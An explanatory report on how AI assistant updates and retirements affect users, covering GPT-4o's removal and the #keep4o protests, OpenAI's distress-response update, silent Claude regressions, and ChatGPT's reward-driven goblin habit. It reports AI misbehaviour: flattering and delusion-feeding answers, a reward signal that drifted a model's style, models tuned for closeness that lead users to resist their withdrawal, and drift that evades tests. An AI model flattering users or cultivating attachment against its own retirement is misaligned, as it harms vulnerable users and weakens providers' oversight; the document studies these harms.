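GPT‑4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu, reports that only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for longer. OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT, so it put several models behind its router. It also removed the older models from the menu. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT‑4o write its own eulogy.

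OpenAI publicised GPT‑5 in advance, but many people did not expect to lose the old models. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user compared GPT‑4o to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. An English-speaking user complained that GPT‑5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT‑4o within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Subscribers could choose GPT‑4o again, while free users stayed on GPT‑5.

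The protesters organised under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27 per cent). Other posts came from people who had built their work around GPT‑4o, one of whom called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Another wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* attributes the collective protest mainly to OpenAI forcing the switch on people, not to attachment alone. That conclusion is reasonable given the posts, but some people may have written about consumer choice because they were embarrassed to admit loving a chatbot.

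### Safer answers to people in distress, October 2025

Two months later, on 3 October 2025, OpenAI again began changing everyone's assistant, this time to help people in crisis. It had trained GPT‑5 Instant, the faster version of its default model, to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help. ChatGPT users did not have to install or choose anything to get the update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reported the first results.

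The table shows how many users OpenAI thinks have such conversations in a given week, and how much the answers improved by three measures.

| Subject | Users in a week | Fewer failing answers in real use, against August's GPT‑5 | Fewer undesired answers according to clinicians, against GPT‑4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August's GPT‑5 and the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
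| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people and 0.07 per cent is about 560,000. EMARKETER gives a combined total of 2.4 million for suicidal thinking and attachment, but some people belong to both groups, so the true total is probably lower.

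Rare events are also hard to count. If 15 of every 10,000 users are planning suicide, a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag about 115 people, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates could change substantially.

OpenAI did most of the grading itself. Its systems produced the figures for real use and the automated tests by checking answers against detailed guides, which OpenAI wrote and outside experts reviewed. OpenAI also used these guides to train the model, so a good score is less impressive, as with the thumbs ratings in April.

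The clinicians' assessments are a better check than the automated tests. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from different models. They belonged to OpenAI's own network of physicians, though OpenAI calls them independent, and some members of that network had written ideal answers for the company. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of verdicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They also found much smaller improvements than the automated tests did. On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell by almost 90 per cent, from 73 to 8 per cent, while the clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers. The comparison is not exact, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT‑4o and the questions may have differed, but 39 per cent is the safer figure to quote.

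OpenAI did not say what share of real answers had failed before the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many people it helped. Platformer criticised one of the company's examples of a good answer. In that example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT recommends human company but then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. Platformer's reporter doubted that asking for a compliment was a good way to reduce dependence.

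Still, a fall of even 39 per cent is a large benefit when it reaches so many people at once. The update also affected people who had chosen another model, because the router could override their choice during a sensitive or emotional chat, as Nick Turley had confirmed in late September. Subscribers who had got GPT‑4o back could therefore lose it again in the conversations where its warmth mattered most to them.

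### The retirement of GPT‑4o, February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

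Business and education customers could keep the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI made no changes to the API at first, but on 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that corresponded to the one in ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Developers could then use only versions from November 2024 or earlier, not the one people had been using in the app.

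Four people with AI companions described their reactions in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. One, a 45-year-old mother named Abbey, considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion named Lucian. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Her case supports both sides of the argument, because she could be badly hurt by suddenly losing the assistant or by having it always available.

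### How many people the protests represent

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent how small a minority the protesters were. Applied to all 800 million weekly users, it would mean 800,000 people. The number on any one day was probably smaller, because not everyone uses ChatGPT daily, but the number who used GPT‑4o at some point in a month would have been larger. More importantly, most users could not choose the model, because only paying subscribers had the menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had a choice.

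Users also tend to keep the default model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that they "largely ignored the model switcher". Low use of an older model is therefore weak evidence that everyone else preferred the new one, because it partly reflects how few people open the menu.

Public protest is an even poorer guide to what most users think. Wu found 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Even if each came from a different person, only about one in 13,000 weekly users would have posted. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users and probably react more strongly than the average person, though he suspected that average users are affected too. A poll cited in the same article lends some support to his suspicion. It found that 27 per cent of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship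 advice or social connection, and most of them would never join a campaign like #keep4o.

The protests are therefore good evidence of how losing a model can affect someone, but they don't reliably indicate how often it does. A company could find out by surveying a random sample of users, including those on free plans, before and after a replacement.

### GPT‑5.6 and shorter notice periods

Replacements have become routine since then. OpenAI retired GPT‑5.2 on 12 June 2026 and moved existing chats to GPT‑5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). It retired GPT‑5.5 on 14 October.

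The next model facing retirement is GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced for paying subscribers on 9 July 2026. In August, OpenAI gave them a version tuned for everyday chats, as its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes. On 23 November, it announced that it was aiming to retire the model from ordinary chats on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. If OpenAI keeps to that date, GPT‑5.6 Sol will have lasted 167 days in ChatGPT, compared with 641 for GPT‑4o. A few groups will keep access to GPT‑5.6 models, including some business customers in the United Arab Emirates.

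GPT‑6.2 Sol is the new default (Qué!, 2026, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*). OpenAI tuned it for chat and improved its image understanding, instruction following and web research, according to *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026). Fans of GPT‑5.6 called the replacement inferior, and one described the change as "painful" (Blake, 2026, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*). OpenAI's notice did not say how many people still used GPT‑5.6. Free users had never had the Sol version, so the loss affects subscribers.

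OpenAI's notice periods have varied a good deal.

| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o, first removal | At GPT‑5's launch | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT‑5 | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT‑4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT‑4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
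| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

GPT‑4o had the most devoted users of any model in the table, but they got the shortest notice apart from the first removal. Users of GPT‑5, which was removed the same day, got about three months' notice. GPT‑4o's users had known since August 2025 that it would go eventually, but not when they would need to finish moving their work.

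### Freedom to withdraw a model and the claim to continuity

Providers have good reasons to withdraw old models. OpenAI says this lets it concentrate on improving the models most people use, and every extra model needs servers, testing and repairs. Safety is a stronger reason. If the October update gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT‑4o on the same difficult questions, GPT‑4o gave roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as many. The company also has a legal interest in removing a riskier model. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

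Users' attachment to a model can't be a sufficient reason to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If such opposition always succeeded, the models that made people most dependent would be the hardest to remove. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT‑4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. That was cruel to say to grieving users, but the worry behind it is legitimate.

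The users' case is that someone who has spent a year adapting their work to one model can't simply move to another, even if the new one scores better on every test. Wu compares this with ordinary software, where researchers recommend that a company first mark a feature as outdated, tell developers what to use instead, and only then remove it. OpenAI promises advance notice before it retires models from the API, and people who rely on ChatGPT for their job or for emotional support have at least as good a claim to that notice.

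Users have a much stronger claim to notice than to having a model kept indefinitely. Giving notice is relatively easy for the provider, and it keeps a faulty model in use for only a few more weeks. Providers should be free to shorten or skip notice when the danger is urgent. Nobody would have wanted OpenAI to give a month's warning before it rolled back the flattering update of April 2025. But urgency can't justify giving only 15 days' notice for GPT‑4o, because OpenAI had restored that model voluntarily and offered it for six months.

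It is less clear how much advance notice reduces distress. The rise in negative posts was smaller for ChatGPT, where OpenAI had advertised the new model, than for Replika, where Luka had said nothing. But Replika's users were far more likely to have an intimate relationship with the product, which alone could explain the difference. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of research posted on OpenAI's forum, recommends gradual "sunset modes", readable chat exports, and a review of the psychological effects before any major update. Its evidence comes mainly from public Reddit posts in English, and nobody has yet tested the proposed designs with users.

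Advance notice also leaves the change just as uniform, since everybody still moves on the same day. Keeping old versions available would spread people across several models, so a new fault would not reach them all. OpenAI lets enterprise and education customers switch on some older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But the old faults remain, and the people most likely to stay with a model like GPT‑4o are those most attached to it, who may also be the most vulnerable to its flattery.

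A transition of two or three months for everyone, including free users, seems the best compromise when the danger isn't urgent. Meanwhile, the provider can send conversations about suicide or delusions to a safer model, as OpenAI did. Many #keep4o supporters would dislike that, but it protects people in the most dangerous conversations and leaves other conversations unchanged. It would be easier to accept if the app showed every switch between models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked, but users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

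## Changes that took weeks or months to notice, 2025 and 2026

People who lost GPT‑4o or their Replika companion noticed the same day. Other changes went unexplained for weeks or months, because each answer looked normal or because only some users got bad ones. Users often complained early, but providers receive complaints all the time, whether or not they have changed anything.

### An early dispute about GPT‑4

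In the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT‑4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on the same questions. GPT‑4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while the older GPT‑3.5 improved. GPT‑4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

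*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, pointed out that the first version had asked only about prime numbers. The critique also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither usually did the division. On this view, OpenAI had changed which answer the model tended to give, not its ability to identify primes. The figures of 84 and 51 per cent come from a revised version of the study that covers both kinds of number. A model that always says "composite" would score 50 per cent on an even mix, which fits the June result well, but the March score of 84 per cent is harder to explain by a single repeated answer.

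The critique also conceded that a change in a model's behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability if their carefully worded prompts stop working. It suggested that people may complain even when nothing has gone wrong, because they notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones meant for a coming version that could read much longer texts. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was spread across servers made the error much more common, and two days later it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had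 at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

Two more faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally made the model choose words it should almost never choose, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The other fault also affected the choice of words. A model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find those words, but an error in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) sometimes made the method leave out the most likely word. Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler error. Whether the error occurred depended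 on things like which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why partial reach confused the diagnosis

The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. If 1,000 people send 50 messages each and 1 per cent of all messages go wrong at random, about 395 people get at least one bad answer, and hardly anybody gets more than two or three. If the routing is completely sticky, ten people get only bad answers and the other 990 get none. When one of the ten posts that Claude has become useless, 99 out of 100 people who read the post find that it works well for them, and an engineer who tries the same prompt will almost certainly reach a healthy server too.

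Such a fault is also hard to see in an average score. If Claude normally completes 80 per cent of a set of tasks but only 60 per cent of those that are misrouted, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests lowers the overall score to 79.84 per cent. Even in the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the score would have been 76.8 per cent.

With three faults at once, users reported different and sometimes contradictory symptoms on different models. Anthropic described this as a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause", as InfoQ quotes it. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones that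 users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they were trying to explain.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not at first connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for the detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. The company also decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers the public uses, since a test that always reaches the right server can't detect misrouting.

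### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later Anthropic had another set of overlapping problems, this time in the software around the model. It lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced the bug that erased earlier reasoning on 26 March, and added the length limit to the system prompt on 16 April. Users complained from early March until the last fix on 20 April.

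The lower default differs from the other changes because Anthropic's tests largely picked up its effects, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company considered this a good trade-off and explained the change in a notice inside the program. Users soon objected. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days, most of which it spent trying to make the new default acceptable rather than finding out what was wrong.

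The bug was much harder to find. On every turn, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, which shows why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of this history for a while to make the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity the copy is gone and the servers must process everything again, so dropping the old reasoning at that point would save work. But the bug kept dropping it on later turns. A programmer might come back from lunch, ask for a repair that involved two files and get a muddled result, because Claude would work out how the first file had to change, change it, and then reach the second file with no record of why. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was still using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. The bug also stopped the servers from reusing their stored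 copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowances unexpectedly fast.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of automated test and use by staff. The bug took effect only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran straight through a new session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code in other repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

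The length limit applied to final answers and also to the text between tool calls, which it capped at 25 words. Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3 per cent drop only because it was already investigating the other complaints and had begun removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations.

A drop that small is easy to miss. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 70 to 67 per cent takes roughly 3,700 tasks with each version. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task reduces that number, often substantially. A large test on the wrong subject would still have missed the drop, since only one of the broader evaluations showed it.

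Users had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls. In these sessions, Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first, and its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes it identified. Some users told Fortune they felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

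Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, which did not change, but it is a less satisfying answer to the people who complained in March, because the company had knowingly traded some quality for speed in the product they used. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that cost was the real reason for discarding old reasoning. Anthropic says the change was meant to reduce users' cost of resuming a session, so the suspicion isn't absurd, but nothing published shows that the company misstated its motive.

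### Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 to April 2026

Beginning with GPT‑5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Of OpenAI's cases, this one took the longest to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the change to a reward signal for one optional personality.

The company first measured the change in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT‑5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT‑5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

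Mentions of the creatures became much more common after GPT‑5.4, so OpenAI investigated again, this time grouping responses by the personality the user had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt contained instructions to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin".

These figures show how concentrated the habit was. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

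Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

Everyone else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

26.7 ÷ 0.342 = 78

Responses in the Nerdy personality therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses elsewhere. If the mentions had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

The prompt asked for playful language, which partly explains this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers the model had written during training, with and without the creatures, for the same task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The signal was supposed to reward playfulness in general, and goblin metaphors evidently counted as playful.

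The other third of the mentions came from people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but all the personalities share one set of weights. As training went on, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The model had learned the habit more generally than OpenAI intended.

Training on the model's own answers then reinforced the habit. Companies often use a model's answers as examples when they train it further or train its successor. Suppose a company has 1,000 draft answers, 20 of which mention a goblin, and it keeps the better-scoring half. If the reward gives a goblin draft a 60 per cent chance of being kept instead of 50, about 12 of the 500 chosen examples will mention one, which raises the share from 2 to 2.4 per cent. If the next model copies that share and the company repeats the process with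 the same reward, the share passes 4 per cent after four rounds, although the increase in each round is too small to look suspicious.

OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT‑5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT‑5.5 before it found the cause, and mentions of creatures increased again in that model even though it never had a Nerdy option. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Willison recorded the instruction on 28 April. Engadget's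 *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people spotted it after GPT‑5.5's release. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

The explanation is convincing, although OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without the suspect reward, as was also the case with the flattering update. The creatures returned in GPT‑5.5 without the personality or its prompt, which is good evidence that the habit had got into the shared training data.

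### How long each change took to notice

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Times run from the day the change reached users.

| Change | First noticed | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Replika loses erotic role-play, 2023 | At once | Restored it for existing users after seven weeks |
| Gemini's historical images, 2024 | By one user after about a week, widely after three | Switched off pictures of people the next day |
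| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Almost at once | Withdrew the update within about five days |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Within hours | Published an explanation the next day |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Within hours | Paused the bot after 16 hours |
| GPT‑4o removed, August 2025 | At once | Restored it for subscribers within 24 hours |
| Claude's routing error, August 2025 | Complaints jumped after 24 days | Corrected it after 30 days |
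| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 | Within the month | Traced the cause after about four months |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Within weeks | Restricted it in January |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Soon after release | Reversed it after 34 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | Among complaints already arriving | Fixed it after 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | By Anthropic's tests, within four days | Withdrew it after four days |

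The best predictor of quick discovery is how strange a single answer looks. One post praising Hitler shows that something has gone wrong, but a single mention of a goblin can seem charming, and a clumsy piece of code is ordinary. A milder case from August 2026 fits this pattern. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes how a journalist noticed ChatGPT swearing unprompted, asked colleagues and quickly found two Reddit threads about it, all apparently within days. These anecdotes don't establish that OpenAI had changed anything, but a swear word is much easier to notice than slightly shallower reasoning.

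Changes are also easier to notice when people can compare answers. Grok's replies were public, so anybody could see that strangers were getting the same odd response. Conversations with Claude are private, and sticky routing gave each user a consistent but misleading impression of how well Claude worked. Programmers have an advantage because Claude Code keeps session files, which Laurenzo could count. Somebody who asks an assistant about a rash or a tenancy agreement rarely has comparable records from a month earlier. Even programmers lose this advantage when no one reads the answers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in automated work, a decline in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

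In several cases, people noticed the change quickly but the company was slow to act. OpenAI had counted the goblin mentions by November and judged them harmless. Users soon told Anthropic about the lower effort, but it kept the setting for a month. Replika's users noticed immediately and waited seven weeks. Better monitoring would have helped little in these cases, because the delay came from how each company weighed what it already knew.

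### Changes that nobody has noticed

These episodes are a biased sample because they include only changes that somebody noticed. Suppose providers make 100 harmful changes, of which 20 are glaring and 80 are subtle. If people discover 90 per cent of the glaring ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, the public will hear of 18 glaring changes and 8 subtle ones. About seven in ten of the known changes will then be glaring, compared with two in ten of all harmful changes.

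The cases in this section are some evidence against that worry, because the changes were subtle and people still found them, but the way each one came to light is less reassuring. The routing error ran for 24 days at a low level, and complaints jumped only when it was no longer subtle, after an unrelated change had begun to make it far more common, eventually by a factor of 20. Anthropic found the effect of the length limit because it was already looking into two other problems. The goblin mentions involved a rare word that a computer could count, and OpenAI counted it because one researcher had happened to see a few. If the same reward had instead made the model slightly more optimistic about risky investments, OpenAI would have had no such word to search for.

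A dedicated investigation may also miss a fault. In October 2025 users complained that Codex had deteriorated, and its team investigated. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported no "conclusive large issue", only shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. A user, johnzfitch, disagreed. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch's account, OpenAI had released a faulty security measure on 1 October and the investigation missed it. johnzfitch says he or she traced the fault and reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. This is one person's account, and a single missed fault doesn't prove that the team was wrong about the larger decline.

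Outsiders sometimes find a change that no one had complained about, if they have an earlier measurement to compare against. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used the same API model name for GPT‑5 as an earlier project had in August 2025. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as feeding a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT‑4o scored about the same both times, so differences in how the two projects ran the test probably don't explain the change. OpenAI began releasing safer answers for people in distress on 3 October, which may well be the cause.

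That unnoticed change was an improvement, but a change for the worse could also have arrived under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT‑4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Most outsiders test through the API because it is cheaper, so they can't assume they are measuring what the public gets.

Kaplan's laboratory study *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) shows how a change could escape even a regular test. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, it behaved no differently from a model trained only on good advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters, but with reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. An early run also showed that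 drift could be concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour without changing the overall score.

Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, in models far smaller than Claude or GPT‑5, so the study doesn't show that any deployed assistant has changed in this way. The result is relevant because providers routinely adjust reasoning time, as Anthropic did on 4 March and OpenAI did in January 2026. A company that tests its model only at a longer reasoning setting could miss a tendency that appears when it releases the model at a shorter one.

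The argument about undiscovered changes is therefore sound, but it doesn't show how many there are. The 10 per cent in the example above is invented, and nobody has published a real figure. A provider could adapt Kaplan's method to obtain one, by privately making small, known changes to test copies of its model and counting how many its monitoring caught. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance alone. Without both checks, a provider that reports no change in its assistant can't say how large a change it would have missed.

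## How the same error in millions of conversations differs from scattered errors

A faulty update can reach a huge number of people even if the provider catches it within days. Reach is easiest to estimate for the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because OpenAI published the dates and economists have since counted ChatGPT's messages.

### How many messages the April 2025 update affected

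The estimate multiplies the number of messages a day by the number of days the update was live, the share of messages the changed model handled, and the share in which flattery could do harm.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million users of ChatGPT's consumer plans were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. April's total was lower, at about 1.8 billion messages a day if that month's 500 million weekly users wrote as often as July's users did. TechSpot reports that daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion in June 2025. Steady percentage growth between those dates would put April at about 1.9 billion.

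The update was live for about five days but fully rolled out for only about two and a half. Counting half of the rollout and half of the rollback gives a middle estimate of three and a half days. The figure of 50 to 90 per cent for GPT‑4o's share of messages is a guess, because some people had chosen other models and OpenAI has not disclosed the share.

The share in which flattery matters is the hardest to estimate. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's finding that only 1.9 per cent of messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. Flattery can also mislead people who want an opinion on their own work, and in roughly another tenth of messages users ask ChatGPT to edit or criticise a text. Many of those texts need only minor corrections, such as to punctuation, so the middle estimate uses 5 per cent.

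| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 1.7 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Days live | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Share handled by the changed model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share in which flattery matters | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Messages affected | about 40 million | about 230 million | about 1.1 billion |

If we also assume an average of four messages per conversation, the middle estimate is nearly 60 million conversations. The high estimate is about 27 times the low one, and the last assumption alone accounts for a factor of six.

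None of these figures is a count of people harmed. The earlier version of GPT‑4o was flattering too, so the update caused only the extra flattery. If the update made one in ten of those replies worse, the middle estimate falls to 23 million. OpenAI could replace most of these guesses with measurements from its own records, but it has not published any.

Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in mid-2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so they probably received a similar share of the flattery. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If they write as often as users did in July 2025, a comparable update today would affect more than twice as many messages. They may well write more often, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

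### Why shared errors don't average out

If a million people each consult a different adviser, and every adviser gives bad advice 5 per cent of the time, about 50,000 people will get bad advice. If they all consult one assistant with the same error rate, the expected number is still 50,000, but the actual number can be very different.

How different depends on the correlation, *r*, between errors in any two conversations. It is 0 if an error in one conversation tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always go wrong together. Let *n* be the number of conversations and *s*² the variance of each, a measure of how far a single result tends to stray from its average. The variance of the total has *n* terms of *s*², one for each conversation, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

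Variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The typical deviation is the square root of this variance. With a million conversations, it is *s*/1000 if *r* is 0 and about *s*/10 if *r* is 0.01. A correlation of one per cent therefore makes the deviation about a hundred times larger, and the average over a million conversations is about as unpredictable as the average over 100 independent ones. Adding more conversations hardly reduces the deviation, because the variance can never fall below *rs*².

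If advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time, *s* is about 0.22. With separate advisers, the number of people who get bad advice will usually be within a few hundred of 50,000. With a correlation of 0.01, that number can easily be 20,000 higher or lower.

An occasional worse release is enough to produce that correlation. Suppose nine out of ten releases of an assistant have an error rate of 4.25 per cent, and the tenth has a rate of 11.75 per cent. The long-run average is 5 per cent, and the correlation is just over 0.01. Under an ordinary release, 42,500 of the million users get bad advice, fewer than with separate advisers. Under the bad one, 117,500 do. A shared cause leaves the expected number of errors unchanged but makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

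Even if the average number of errors is the same, errors that happen together can do more harm than scattered ones. The difference might not matter if each error did the same harm however many others occurred, but some harms get worse when they arrive together. A poison helpline that can take 70,000 calls will cope with 50,000 every time, but it will fail when 117,500 people need it at once. A provider also makes few releases, so it may take a long time for the good ones to make up for a bad one. At five major updates a year, as with GPT‑4o, a one-in-ten chance of failure means a bad release about every two years.

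The formula simplifies by treating every pair of conversations alike. An update that makes the assistant more flattering will affect conversations about business plans more than conversations about long division. The formula also assumes that the average error rate is the same for one shared assistant as for many separate advisers. A company with a billion users can afford far more testing than a million separate advisers could, so its average may well be lower. That is the best argument for sharing one assistant, and a large enough improvement in the average could easily outweigh the harm from an occasional bad release.

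### The parallel in engineering

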